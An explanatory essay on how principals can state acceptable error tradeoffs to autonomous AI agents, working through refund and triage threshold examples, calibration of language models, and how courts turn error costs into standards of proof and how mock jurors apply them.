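# Communicating acceptable error tradeoffs to autonomous AI agents

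## From error costs to a decision threshold

An AI agent is a software system, today usually a language model with access to tools, that takes actions as well as giving advice. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for, and a deployer is a principal who puts an agent to work in a business or public service. Agents answer customers, approve payments, sort medical enquiries and change code. They act under uncertainty, so they make some errors, and principals rarely mind all errors equally. An agent makes a false positive error when it acts but should not have, and a false negative error when it fails to act but should have. Communicating an acceptable error tradeoff means telling the agent how many errors of one kind its principal would accept to avoid one of the other.

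Courts faced the same problem long before computers existed. They use standards of proof, which state how sure a judge or jury must be before deciding for the party that bears the burden. For software agents, the usual starting point is a short calculation of the required probability, based on how bad each kind of error would be.

For example, an online shop might use an agent to handle refund requests. Refunding an invalid claim costs the shop $40, and refusing a valid one costs $10 in complaints and lost business. The agent can also pass the claim to an employee, whose time costs $2. For each claim, the agent looks at the order, the photographs and the customer's history, and estimates the probability p that the claim is valid.

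### Refund or refuse

Leave the employee out for the moment. A refund is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is 40 × (1 − p). A refusal is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is 10 × p. At p = 0.9 refunding costs $4 on average and refusing costs $9, and the agent should refund. At p = 0.7 the figures are $12 and $7, and it should refuse, even though the claim is more likely valid than not. The two costs are equal at p = 0.8. In general, writing c_FP for the cost of a false positive and c_FN for the cost of a false negative, the decision threshold is

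p* = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

and here 40 / (40 + 10) = 0.8.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out this rule for machine learning and noted its counterintuitive consequence that the best action may be the one suited to the less likely case. For example, a bank can be right to block a large card payment that is probably legitimate. A threshold of 0.5, which a system gets if its designers maximise accuracy, is correct only when the two errors cost the same.

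Multiplying both costs by ten does not change the threshold, so for a choice between two actions the principal needs to supply only the cost ratio, in this case four to one. Both costs must be measured from the same baseline, which is how the shop would have fared had it handled that claim correctly. Elkan warned that this is easy to get wrong. For example, a shop that charges $10 of lost goodwill to every wrongful refusal and also credits $10 of goodwill to every rightful refund has counted the same $10 twice, which lowers its threshold from 0.8 to 0.67.

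Costs can also differ from claim to claim. If the item is a $200 coat, a wrong refund may cost $200 while a wrong refusal still costs $10, so the threshold rises to 0.95. For a $10 pair of socks, it is 0.5. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) uses a separate threshold for each record in such cases. A principal who gives the agent the costs therefore tells it more than one who gives only a threshold of 0.8.

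### Passing the case to a person

The agent can also escalate, which means handing the decision to a human or a more reliable system at some cost. Here, escalating to the employee costs 2. Refunding beats escalating when 40 × (1 − p) is less than 2, which means p is above 0.95. Refusing beats escalating when 10 × p is less than 2, which means p is below 0.2. The agent therefore escalates when p is between 0.2 and 0.95.

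When escalation costs $5, the agent no longer uses the old threshold of 0.8 and instead escalates claims between 0.5 and 0.875 to the employee. The case for escalation is strongest at 0.8, where deciding alone costs the most, $8 whichever way the agent decides. If escalation cost more than $8, the agent would never escalate and would return to the single threshold.

Chow published a similar rule in 1970 for errors of equal cost, which *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) restates. If each error costs 1 and passing the case on costs c, the rule is to act when the probability that acting is correct is above 1 − c, refuse when it is below c, and pass on the rest. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) require the agent's confidence in its intended action to exceed 1 minus the escalation cost divided by the error cost. For a refund, that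 threshold is 1 − 2/40 = 0.95. For a refusal, it is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8, so the agent must be 80 per cent sure that the claim is invalid, which is equivalent to the 0.2 threshold for the probability that it is valid.

The $2 has to include every cost of escalation. If employees' own mistakes add an average of $1 per case, escalation costs $3 and the thresholds move to 0.925 and 0.3.

When more than two states of the world are possible, the certainty an agent needs before acting depends on what it might be wrong about. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) calculates this certainty for a robot that can execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. The paper assigns a cost of 20 to executing an unsafe instruction and 3 to executing one that the robot cannot carry out. If an instruction could only be clear or infeasible, the robot should execute it when the probability that it is clear is above 2/3. If it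 could only be clear or unsafe, that probability must be above 18/19.

### Answering or abstaining

Question answering poses the same choice in points instead of dollars. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, an error costs λ points, and abstaining, which means declining to answer, earns 0. A model with confidence p in its answer can expect p − λ(1 − p) points from giving it. That is positive, and so better than abstaining, when

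p > λ / (1 + λ)

The model should answer when it is more than 50 per cent confident if λ = 1, more than 75 per cent if λ = 3, and more than 90 per cent if λ = 9. The refund formula gives the same thresholds when λ is the loss from a false positive and the forgone point is the loss from a false negative.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) start from the threshold and derive the penalty. They propose that a test state a confidence target t in its instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each error, which makes answering worthwhile exactly when confidence exceeds t. (The paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.) Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers only as right or wrong, which is equivalent to λ = 0 and a threshold of zero, so a guess is always worth making. A deployer may want a model to hold back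 when its confidence is below 90 per cent, but most of the tests used to compare models do not reward this.

### Who supplies what

Each of these rules needs a probability and a set of costs. The agent can estimate the probability because it has examined the claim, but the costs depend on what the shop values, which the photographs don't show. Derner describes CATWAY's design as separating "what the model knows from what the operator values".

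Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, make the same separation in emergency medicine. Two clinicians can agree on how likely a patient is to need emergency care and still make different recommendations, because they weigh a missed emergency against an unnecessary hospital visit differently. If a missed emergency is ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the threshold for sending the patient to hospital is 1/11, or about 9 per cent. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 50 per cent. A patient with a 20 per cent chance of an emergency would therefore be sent to hospital under the first threshold but not the second.

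Keeping costs separate from probabilities lets the shop change its costs before a holiday season without changing how the agent estimates probabilities. It also makes bad decisions easier to fix, because a bad probability requires better evidence or a better model, while a wrong cost ratio requires a clearer instruction.

### Operating points and the ROC curve

Applying a threshold to many cases produces a pair of error rates, called the operating point. *ROC Analysis* (Flach, 2016) gives an example of twenty cases, ten positive and ten negative, each with a score between 0 and 1. If we treat these as ten valid and ten invalid refund claims and apply the shop's costs, three possible thresholds give the following results.

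| Refund above | Valid claims refunded | Invalid claims refunded | Errors | Cost to the shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 | $150 |
| 0.65 | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 5 | $80 |
| 0.8 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 6 | $60 |

A threshold of 0.65 produces the fewest mistakes, but the shop is better off at 0.8, where all the mistakes are the cheap kind.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of valid claims refunded against the share of invalid claims refunded, with one point for every possible threshold. Changing the threshold moves the agent along the curve, which reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Only better information or better judgement raises the curve. The best point on it depends on the cost ratio and the mix of claims, since an agent that sees mostly invalid claims has more chances to make the $40 mistake of refunding one.

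The distinction matters when people judge a deployed system. In tests by Ramaswamy and colleagues, the consumer service ChatGPT Health identified only about 48 per cent of emergencies and wrongly referred about 10 per cent of other cases. Yamin and colleagues ran several language models on the same cases, and models from other families caught 94 to 100 per cent of emergencies, with false-alarm rates of 12 to 28 per cent. Yet all the models, including the one that reportedly powered the service, were very good at ranking patients by risk. Much of the gap therefore looks like a difference in operating point. That doesn't explain all of it, because the service caught fewer emergencies than the underlying model's probabilities would have allowed at the same false-alarm rate.

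A rule that treats scores as probabilities needs more than a good ranking. A common measure of ranking ability is the area under the ROC curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen valid claim scores higher than a randomly chosen invalid one. For Flach's twenty cases it is 0.80. Halving every score leaves it at 0.80 because the order does not change, but no claim then reaches the threshold, so the agent refuses all twenty and the shop loses $100.

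### Calibration, and what its absence costs

An agent is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the stated thing is true, so about 80 per cent of the claims it puts at 0.8 turn out valid. Calibration alone does not make an agent useful. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, give the example of a forecast that assigns every case the same average probability. If 70 per cent of claims are valid, an agent that reports 0.7 for each is perfectly calibrated, but it escalates every one. An agent also does not need to be calibrated at every probability. Flores and colleagues point out that a single threshold works as long as each case's score falls on the same side of it as the true probability. The refund agent therefore needs its scores to fall on the correct side of 0.2 and 0.95.

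Suppose that the agent reports a 0.96 probability of validity for each claim in a group, but only 80 per cent of them are valid. Since 0.96 exceeds the threshold of 0.95, it refunds them. It expects to lose 0.04 × $40 = $1.60 per refund, a little less than the $2 cost of escalating to an employee. The actual average loss is 0.2 × $40 = $8, four times the cost of escalating, even though the shop stated its costs correctly and the agent applied them correctly.

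DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove the general result that a constant bias in the agent's probabilities shifts its effective threshold by the same amount, and that expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction. An agent that overstates its probabilities by 0.16 will refund claims whose true probability is as low as 0.79. From the outside, it behaves like a well-calibrated agent whose principal had set the cost of a wrong refund at about $9.50. Understatement wastes money less noticeably, because employees are paid to check claims that were never in much doubt.

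Language models have this problem. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025, which reported 88 per cent confidence on average and were right 79 per cent of the time. The models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. This is a problem for a refund desk, where the hard claims most need an employee. Poor calibration persists in newer models. Yamin and colleagues tested a set that included GPT-5.4 and Claude Fable 5, and found most of the models poorly calibrated on the triage cases.

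Agents' confidence scores are even less reliable on long tasks. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) studied agents based on four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number, and averages over whole runs hid overconfidence that appeared late. The paper also shows that calibration at each step does not guarantee calibration for the whole task. If an agent is right with probability 0.99 at each of twenty steps, the chance of an error-free run can be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.99, depending on whether the errors occur in different runs or the same ones. The refund threshold of 0.95 falls within that range. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes from its own tests that agents' confidence scores are useful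 for ranking cases but need recalibration before they are used as probabilities.

### How the message can fail

Even with good probabilities, the principal's costs may not reach the decision, and this can happen in three ways.

If the principal never states the costs, the agent still applies some tradeoff when it refunds some claims and refuses others, but nobody chose that tradeoff. Yamin and colleagues found that these default tradeoffs differed widely between models, and that the same model's tradeoff changed with how much it reasoned before answering.

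The agent may misunderstand an instruction like "Be 95 per cent sure before you refund." This could set a threshold for each claim or an error-rate cap, which limits the share of all refunds that may be wrong. Under a cap, an agent with many easy claims could refund a few that it is only 70 per cent sure of and stay within the limit.

The agent may also understand the costs but not apply them. It can correctly work out that a four-to-one ratio implies a threshold of 0.8, then refund a claim to which it assigned a probability of 0.6. Derner, summarizing earlier experiments, reports that stated penalties left models' willingness to abstain almost unchanged in one case, and in another moved it in the right direction but far short of the optimum. Each of these failures, like plain overconfidence, appears in the shop's accounts as the same $40 loss. To tell them apart, the shop needs the agent's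 probability for each claim as well as its decision.

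## How law turns error costs into standards of proof

Like the refund agent, the judge or jury that decides what happened in a disputed case (the fact-finder) works from evidence that leaves some doubt, and either decision may be wrong. Lawmakers give the fact-finder a phrase that describes how sure it must be, rather than stating how bad each error would be. American law has three main phrases. Most civil claims require a preponderance of the evidence, which means that the claim is more likely true than not. Some require clear and convincing evidence, and a criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

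### The three standards and the reasons for them

The best-known explanation of why the standards differ comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *In re Winship* (1970). A New York judge had found that a 12-year-old boy stole $112 from a woman's pocketbook, and the boy faced up to six years in a state institution. State law required only a preponderance of the evidence, and the judge conceded that the proof might not meet the criminal standard. The Supreme Court majority held that the Constitution requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt for criminal charges, including those against children. It reasoned that an accused person stands to lose both liberty and reputation, and that the public needs to trust that the people courts convict are guilty. New York's highest court had called the difference between the two standards "tenuous", but the majority replied that the difference had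 determined the outcome of this case.

Justice Harlan agreed with the result and added an argument similar to the calculation for refunds. A fact-finder can only form a belief about what probably happened, and that belief will sometimes be wrong. With a lower standard, courts free fewer guilty people but convict more innocent ones, so the standard should reflect how bad society considers each error. In a private dispute over money, Harlan thought a mistake in the defendant's favour no more serious than one in the plaintiff's favour, so "more likely than not" is enough. In a criminal trial, he thought it "far worse to convict an innocent man" than to free a guilty one.

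The middle standard is for cases that fit neither description. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), a mother asked Texas courts to commit her son to a mental hospital indefinitely. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a preponderance of the evidence was too low a standard, because a person with far more to lose than the state should not bear an equal share of the risk of error. It also declined to require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, because doctors and relatives can keep trying to get a wrongful commitment corrected. A wrongful release also leaves a seriously ill person without treatment, which makes it worse in that respect than a wrongful acquittal.

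The Court also reasoned that psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that a state might never be able to prove illness and dangerousness beyond a reasonable doubt. Harlan's argument leaves out this concern about the quality of the evidence. If a wrongful commitment were ten times as bad as a wrongful release, and doctors could never be more than 80 per cent sure, the least harmful policy would be to commit nobody. The Court found that outcome unacceptable, which suggests that it did not think wrongful commitment was that much worse than wrongful release.

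In *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a state needs clear and convincing evidence before it ends parents' legal rights to their children. New York had required only a preponderance of the evidence. The majority stressed that the loss is permanent, since New York parents whose rights had ended had no practical way to recover them. Wrongly refusing to end those rights leaves the child in an uncertain position, which is bad but easier to put right. How much an error matters therefore depends on whether anyone can undo it as well as on how severe it is.

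The dissenting justices wanted to evaluate New York's procedures as a whole, including the parents' right to a lawyer and to more than one hearing. The majority answered that lawyers and hearings give the judge information, but only the standard of proof determines how sure the judge must be after considering it. Better procedures can raise the ROC curve, and the standard selects a point on it. The majority also refused to let judges choose the standard case by case, because the parties need to know from the start how the risk of error is divided between them.

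Courts can also favour one side in ways other than raising the standard of proof. Hazel's *Asymmetric Error Costs in Civil Law* describes how the Supreme Court protected newspapers from libel claims in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), because it considered wrongly suppressing speech worse than wrongly permitting a falsehood. The Court raised the standard of proof, made the plaintiff prove that the statement was false, required public officials to show that the publisher knew this or was reckless about it, and reviewed the facts itself. Hazel considers raising the standard the least reliable of these tools, although courts use it most. In *Addington*, the Supreme Court admitted that it knew of no study comparing how jurors apply all three standards, and that the true effect on decisions might be unknowable.

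### From Blackstone's ratio to a number

The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". The legal scholar John Kaplan turned such judgements into thresholds in *Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process* (1968), which Harlan cited in *Winship*. *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (Jellema, 2025) explains that Kaplan treated the ten as a cost ratio. If a false conviction costs 10 and a false acquittal costs 1, the refund formula gives a threshold of 10/11, or about 0.91. Because Blackstone wrote "better", ten is the smallest ratio consistent with his remark, and 0.91 is the lowest threshold. Other writers preferred other ratios.

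| Writer | Guilty people freed to spare one innocent | Threshold for conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Voltaire | 2 | 0.67 |
| Blackstone | 10 | 0.91 |
| John Fortescue | 20 | 0.95 |
| Benjamin Franklin | 100 | 0.99 |

The reasonable-doubt standard may not have begun as a judgement about error costs. Newman (2019), in *Taking Beyond a Reasonable Doubt Seriously*, reports a dispute over its origins. Whitman argues that it was a religious doctrine, meant to reassure jurors that they could convict without risking their own salvation. Posner replies that this fear had lost its force centuries before English judges began using the phrase in the 1780s. Kaplan's reading is therefore best taken as a way to justify and test the standard, whatever its first users intended.

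Modern judges seem to have thresholds of roughly this size in mind. *Statistical Error and Legal Error* (Radford, 1988) cites a 1969 survey in which American judges put proof beyond a reasonable doubt at 89 per cent on average and a preponderance of the evidence at 61 per cent. Those thresholds imply that a wrongful conviction is about eight times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and that a mistaken verdict for the plaintiff is about 1.6 times as bad as one for the defendant. The second ratio is surprising because the civil standard is usually justified on the grounds that the two errors are equally bad. Few judges answered the survey, so the averages are only a rough guide.

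Kaplan's calculation also has a gap. It includes the two kinds of error but omits the two kinds of correct decision, which have values of their own. Laurence Tribe's 1971 correction includes all four outcomes. If U is the value of an outcome, the threshold is

p* = (U_TA − U_FC) / [(U_TA − U_FC) + (U_TC − U_FA)]

where TA is a true acquittal, FC a false conviction, TC a true conviction and FA a false acquittal. Jellema illustrates this with values from the legal scholar Erik Lillquist: 0 for a true acquittal, 1 for a true conviction, −1 for a false acquittal and −10 for a false conviction. A false conviction is still ten times as bad as a false acquittal, but the threshold is 10/12, or 0.83. Different reasonable values for the correct outcomes give thresholds between 0.55 and 0.95, all with the same ten-to-one ratio.

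The refund formula also gives 0.83, as long as each loss is measured from the correct decision, as the shop's costs were. Acquitting a guilty person leaves society with −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2. Convicting an innocent person leaves it with −10 instead of 0, a loss of 10. The agent needs the ratio of these losses, which is five to one, but a principal asked how much worse one error is than the other may truthfully answer "ten times", comparing −10 with −1.

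### A cost ratio is not a ratio of errors

A conviction threshold of 0.91 does not produce a ratio of ten guilty people freed for every innocent person convicted, which some lawyers read Blackstone's remark as setting as a target. Suppose the courts in two cities each try 1,000 people, know each defendant's exact probability of guilt, and convict whenever it is above 0.91.

| City | Defendants | Probability of guilt | Verdict | Innocent people convicted | Guilty people acquitted |
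|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 0.95 | Convict | 30 | 0 |
| A | 200 | 0.8 | Acquit | 0 | 160 |
| A | 200 | 0.1 | Acquit | 0 | 20 |
| B | 900 | 0.95 | Convict | 45 | 0 |
| B | 100 | 0.1 | Acquit | 0 | 10 |

City A convicts 30 innocent people and acquits 180 guilty ones, which is six wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction. City B convicts 45 innocent people and acquits 10 guilty ones. An innocent defendant has a 12 per cent chance of conviction in City A and a 33 per cent chance in City B. Both courts judge probabilities correctly and apply the same threshold, derived from the same cost ratio. Their results differ because City B has fewer doubtful cases.

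City B could reach a ten-to-one ratio of errors only by making worse decisions. It would have to free about 303 of the 900 defendants who are each 95 per cent likely to be guilty. That would spare about 15 innocent people and release about 288 guilty ones, or 19 for each innocent person spared. Someone who thinks a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal should reject that tradeoff.

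According to Jellema, the ratio of errors depends on the standard of proof and also on how many defendants are in fact guilty, how good the evidence is, how accurately courts assess it, and whether other rules, such as those on admissible evidence, already favour the defence. Lawmakers control some of these factors but cannot observe the number of guilty defendants. Many scholars have therefore stopped treating Blackstone's ten-to-one ratio as a target for errors and use it only to compare how bad the two kinds of error are.

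The same confusion can arise when a business audits an agent. A shop that tells its agent that a wrongful refund is four times as bad as a wrongful refusal should not expect four wrongful refusals for every wrongful refund. In the earlier example of twenty claims, the correct threshold of 0.8 produced six wrongful refusals and no wrongful refunds. If the shop wants a particular ratio or rate of errors, it has to ask for that separately and accept that meeting it may cost more.

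### When the threshold changes people's behaviour

Harlan and Kaplan both took the cases before the court as given. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, looks at how the standard of proof affects what people do before any case begins. If courts demand strong evidence, someone considering a harmful act is less likely to face liability, so deterrence weakens. If courts accept weak evidence, people avoid harmless acts that might look bad. Doctors may turn away high-risk patients, and companies may compete less aggressively for fear of antitrust claims. Kaplow argues that the best threshold balances these two effects and depends on almost entirely different facts from those behind the traditional standards.

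Suppose a city fines haulage firms for dumping waste. With a threshold of 0.5, there are 40 dumpings a year, each doing $10,000 of damage, and 30 honest firms leave the business for fear of a wrongful fine. With a threshold of 0.8, there are 70 dumpings and only 5 honest firms leave. If each honest firm is worth $5,000 a year to the city, the lower threshold is better, with losses of $550,000 against $725,000. If each is worth $20,000, the higher threshold is better, with losses of $800,000 against $1 million. These totals don't include how bad a wrongful fine is in itself.

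Kaplow also points out that stricter proof can increase the number of innocent people whom courts punish. Suppose that 100 people engage in a harmless but suspicious-looking trade and courts wrongly punish 10 per cent of them. A stricter standard cuts that risk to 6 per cent, which makes the trade more attractive, and the number of people in it doubles to 200. The courts now punish 12 innocent people instead of 10.

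On this view, "more likely than not" is not necessarily the best civil standard. Kaplow suspects that much of its appeal comes from 50 per cent being the only obvious number between 0 and 100. High stakes alone do not justify a higher standard, because they usually make both errors worse and may leave the ratio of their costs unchanged. Kaplow compares the legal reasoning with medicine, where doctors would weigh the benefit of surgery to patients who are ill against the harm to those who are not. Nobody would argue that, because society has no special stake in the result, doctors should operate whenever an illness is more likely than not.

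Defenders of the traditional standards can answer that a court owes something to the person in front of it, whatever the effect on others. In *Winship* the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that a society valuing each person's freedom and good name should not condemn anyone while reasonable doubt remains. A court that accepted weaker evidence because crime was rising would be using one defendant to influence other people. This reply is strong for criminal trials but weaker for civil claims, where a plaintiff who wrongly loses has also suffered an injustice.

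Kaplow's approach is also hard to put into practice, because a court would need to know how many harmful and harmless acts each possible standard would prevent. Radford, who had earlier noted that uncertainty about verdicts affects behaviour, found no evidence that courts are sophisticated enough to pursue such a policy deliberately. Penalties further complicate the choice of standard, because lawmakers can get similar deterrence from light penalties with a low standard or heavy penalties with a high one. Radford doubted that it is clearly better to convict fewer innocent people but imprison them for longer.

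The 50 per cent rule produces the fewest errors in a fixed set of cases. Casey and Niblett, in *Problems with Probability*, illustrate this with an urn of 80 black balls and 20 white ones. Guessing black every time produces 20 mistakes, while guessing black 80 times and white 20 times produces an expected 28. This is a good reason to use 50 per cent when the errors cost the same and nobody changes their behaviour because of the rule. Kaplow's argument does not undermine this reason under those conditions. Kaplow claims only that the usual reasons for existing thresholds are inadequate, not that the thresholds are too high or too low.

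How much the critique matters for an AI agent depends on the task. Setting a high threshold for sending patients to hospital does not make an illness more common. But if customers learn that a shop's agent pays doubtful refund claims, more of next month's claims may be invalid, and a threshold that minimised the cost of this month's claims will then be too low.

### Why courts avoid numbers

If each standard corresponds to a threshold, a judge could tell the jury the number. American judges rarely do, and doing so can get a verdict overturned. In *McCullough v. State* (1983), the Nevada Supreme Court overturned convictions for possessing drugs and stolen property because the trial judge had tried to quantify reasonable doubt and had given the jury an improper instruction about it. According to LexPlug's summary of the case, the judge had used a scale from zero to ten while questioning possible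 jurors. The court held that reasonable doubt is inherently qualitative and that putting a number on it can lower the prosecution's burden.

If jurors hear that an 80 per cent probability of guilt is enough, they may convict as if a wrongful conviction were only four times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. But this is an objection to choosing a low number, since a judge who said 95 per cent might well raise the burden.

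Nevada also defines reasonable doubt by statute. Under the Nevada Revised Statutes' *Definition of reasonable doubt; no other definition to be given to juries* (2015), it is a doubt that would "govern or control a person in the more weighty affairs of life". In *Collins v. State*, the Nevada Supreme Court explained that a judge's attempt to clarify the standard is a reason to overturn a conviction only if the judge conveyed the concept incorrectly.

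Judges and scholars have given deeper reasons for caution about numerical thresholds. In *Winship*, Harlan quoted the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore's remark that nobody had found a way to measure the intensity of a belief. If jurors cannot tell whether they are 85 or 95 per cent sure, a threshold of 91 per cent gives them little help. Tribe worried that jurors given formulas would come to see their task as mechanical. A state that announced a 91 per cent threshold would also be publicly accepting the conviction of someone with a 9 per cent chance of being innocent, which is hard to reconcile with the *Winship* majority's concern for public confidence. The "beyond a reasonable doubt" standard allows some risk of convicting the innocent too, but without specifying how much.

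The best argument for imprecise wording is that the costs of error differ between cases. Lillquist points out that the same criminal standard covers murder and the manufacture of burglary tools, and penalties from a fine to life in prison. A vague phrase lets jurors demand more certainty when a mistake would be worse. Jellema shows how much this could matter for preventive detention, where a court confines someone because of crimes they may commit in future. A 9 per cent probability of murder could be enough to justify confining someone for three days, while confining someone for two years to prevent a minor assault could require a probability of 91 per cent. Even if neither error is more than twice as bad as the other, the required probability ranges from 33 to 67 per cent.

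But this flexibility only helps if the people applying the standard weigh the possible errors as society would want. The evidence Jellema collects is discouraging. When researchers asked judges what probability of danger would justify a short involuntary commitment, the judges' answers ranged from 1 to 56 per cent. In another study, on the use of restraints in psychiatric hospitals, the median former patient considered one unnecessary restraint as bad as 141 failures to restrain someone who needed it, which implies a threshold above 99 per cent. The median psychiatrist considered one such failure as bad as seven unnecessary restraints, which implies a threshold of 12.5 per cent. With a vague standard, the outcome may depend more on who decides than on the facts of the case. An appeal court will also find it hard to tell whether the decision-maker applied the standard correctly.

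Lillquist sensibly suggests that vague wording is better when the right threshold varies widely between cases and fact-finders can be trusted to find it, and that a fixed threshold is better when the reverse is true. Lillquist is optimistic about criminal juries, partly because courts have used the vague standard of reasonable doubt for so long. That is weak evidence, since courts seldom discover which of their verdicts were wrong. When thresholds vary widely and fact-finders also disagree about the costs of errors, neither option works well.

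Jellema discusses several compromises. Lawmakers could set the standard as a range, such as 0.87 to 0.92, or set separate standards for different types of case. They could also list the considerations a fact-finder must weigh. Some American courts have done this for people who may reoffend, directing fact-finders to consider how serious and how certain the threatened harm is, and whether intervention could prevent it.

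A deployer can state the error costs directly, which a legislature usually cannot do. The instruction is then precise, but the threshold still changes with the case, as with the shop's coats and socks. This removes the main reason for vague wording whenever the principal can put figures on the costs. Wigmore's difficulty remains in a different form, because a language model readily produces a figure for its confidence, but that figure may be wrong.

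### Predicting facts and predicting rulings

Courts in several countries have considered using AI to reduce their backlogs, which raises the question of what a stated probability refers to. Casey and Niblett give the example of a cyclist who is injured while avoiding a speeding car and sues a delivery company for $1 million. Image-recognition software estimates an 80 per cent chance that the car belonged to one of the company's drivers. This prediction concerns a fact that is either true or false, and treating anything above 50 per cent as proved keeps errors low.

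Now suppose the parties agree on who was driving but dispute whether the driver was an employee, for whose negligence the company must pay, or an independent contractor. A model trained on past judgments predicts an 80 per cent chance that a court would say "employee". Here the 80 per cent means that judges would reach that conclusion in 80 of 100 similar cases. The other 20 rulings are not necessarily mistakes, because judges can reasonably disagree about how to apply the law. If courts ruled for the plaintiff whenever the prediction exceeded 50 per cent, all 100 plaintiffs would win instead of 80, which would change the law.

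The effects would extend to cases that settle before trial. Two sides who agree that a plaintiff has an 80 per cent chance of winning $1 million would probably settle for about $800,000. Under the 50 per cent rule they would settle for close to the full amount, and a plaintiff with a 20 per cent chance would get nothing. Plaintiffs with chances of 49 and 51 per cent now settle for similar sums, but under the rule the first would get nothing and the second close to the full amount. Businesses would adjust their precautions accordingly, and lawyers would fight over which model the court should use.

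An agent that learns from its employer's past decisions has the same problem. If the shop trained its refund agent on what employees had approved, a score of 0.8 may mean that four out of five employees would have paid the claim, not that the claim has an 80 per cent chance of being valid. The threshold formula requires the probability that the claim is valid. If the shop uses the approval score instead, the agent will apply a uniform policy that nobody chose to claims on which employees would have disagreed.

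Casey and Niblett consider three other ways to use predicted rulings. A court could award damages in proportion to the probability of liability, so the cyclist would receive $800,000, but a defendant with a 2 per cent chance of losing would always pay something. It could find defendants liable at random in 80 per cent of cases like the cyclist's, which would keep the overall pattern of results but treat identical plaintiffs differently. Or it could follow the model's prediction only when the predicted chance of liability is below 5 or above 95 per cent, and leave the other cases to judges.

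The last proposal has the same form as the refund agent's rule for escalating doubtful claims. Its cut-offs would be right under Chow's rule for errors of equal cost if a judge's time cost one-twentieth as much as a wrong decision. Casey and Niblett do not derive the cut-offs from costs. They warn that a court under pressure to clear its backlog could keep widening the range of cases that the model decides until the system barely differs from the 50 per cent rule.

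## How jurors and judges apply the standard they are given

A standard of proof controls errors only if fact-finders decide differently when the standard changes. In 1985 Dorothy Kagehiro and Clark Stanton published a comparison of all three standards, something the U.S. Supreme Court had lacked in *Addington*. Their results favoured numerical instructions, which American courts avoid, but later experiments have found less support for them.

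Researchers cannot vary the standard at random in real trials, so most of the evidence comes from mock jurors. These are volunteers or paid participants who read or hear a summary of a case, receive an instruction and give a verdict.

### Words against numbers

Kagehiro and Stanton ran two experiments with psychology students, 198 in the first and 220 in the second, who read a summary of the evidence in a civil trial and decided individually whether the plaintiff should win. Some received one of the three standards of proof in ordinary legal language, and others received it as a percentage: 51% for a preponderance of the evidence, 71% for clear and convincing evidence and 91% for proof beyond a reasonable doubt. These percentages correspond to treating a wrongful verdict for the plaintiff as about 1, 2.4 and 10 times as bad as a wrongful verdict for the defendant.

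*Standards of Proof in Civil Litigation* (Schwartz and Seaman, 2013) reports that when jurors were given the standard as a percentage, plaintiffs won less often as the standard rose. When jurors were given the legal wording, verdicts moved in the same direction, but the differences were not statistically significant. Kagehiro's 1990 review, *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions*, adds that instructions combining a percentage with the legal wording also worked. The review explains that a percentage falls on a scale whose ends everyone knows. Jurors can see how far 71 is from 50 and from 100, but they can't place "clear and convincing" in the same way.

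Woody and Greene (2012), in *Jurors' Use of Standards of Proof in Decisions about Punitive Damages*, found no such advantage. Their mock jurors read summaries of two personal injury trials and decided whether the defendant should be liable for punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter and are separate from compensation. Each juror applied one of the three standards, stated in words or in numbers. Jurors were just as likely to find the defendant liable under "beyond a reasonable doubt" as under a preponderance of the evidence, and the format made almost no difference.

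The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because a change of standard should affect only jurors whose estimates lie between the old threshold and the new one. Suppose that 30 of 100 mock jurors think a claim is 80 per cent likely to be true. Raising the threshold from 71 to 91 per cent should change those 30 verdicts. If nobody's estimate lies between 71 and 91, even jurors who apply the standard perfectly would give the same verdicts under both thresholds. Woody and Greene suggest instead that people facing complicated or ambiguous material prefer to rely on a general impression. These explanations are hard to tell apart without the jurors' own estimates.

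Schwartz and Seaman chose a close case to avoid this problem. They recruited 500 jury-eligible Americans online and asked them whether a golf ball patent was invalid because the invention was obvious. The dispute was based on a real case in which two juries had reached opposite conclusions. Under the clear and convincing standard, 27.1 per cent of participants found the patent invalid, compared with 38.3 per cent under a preponderance of the evidence. The difference was statistically significant.

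These were verbal definitions, which had failed in Kagehiro and Stanton's experiments. They may have worked this time because the instructions compared the standards with one another. Participants read that clear and convincing evidence makes something "highly probable", and that this requires more than a preponderance but less than the criminal standard. This comparison gives jurors some of the context that Kagehiro thought only numbers supplied, although the experiment did not test this explanation.

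A third group received the clear and convincing standard and was also told, in one sentence, that the challenger could satisfy the burden more easily because the patent examiner had not considered a key piece of evidence. In this group, 43.6 per cent found the patent invalid, slightly more than under the lower standard. The added sentence seemed to cancel the effect of the higher standard.

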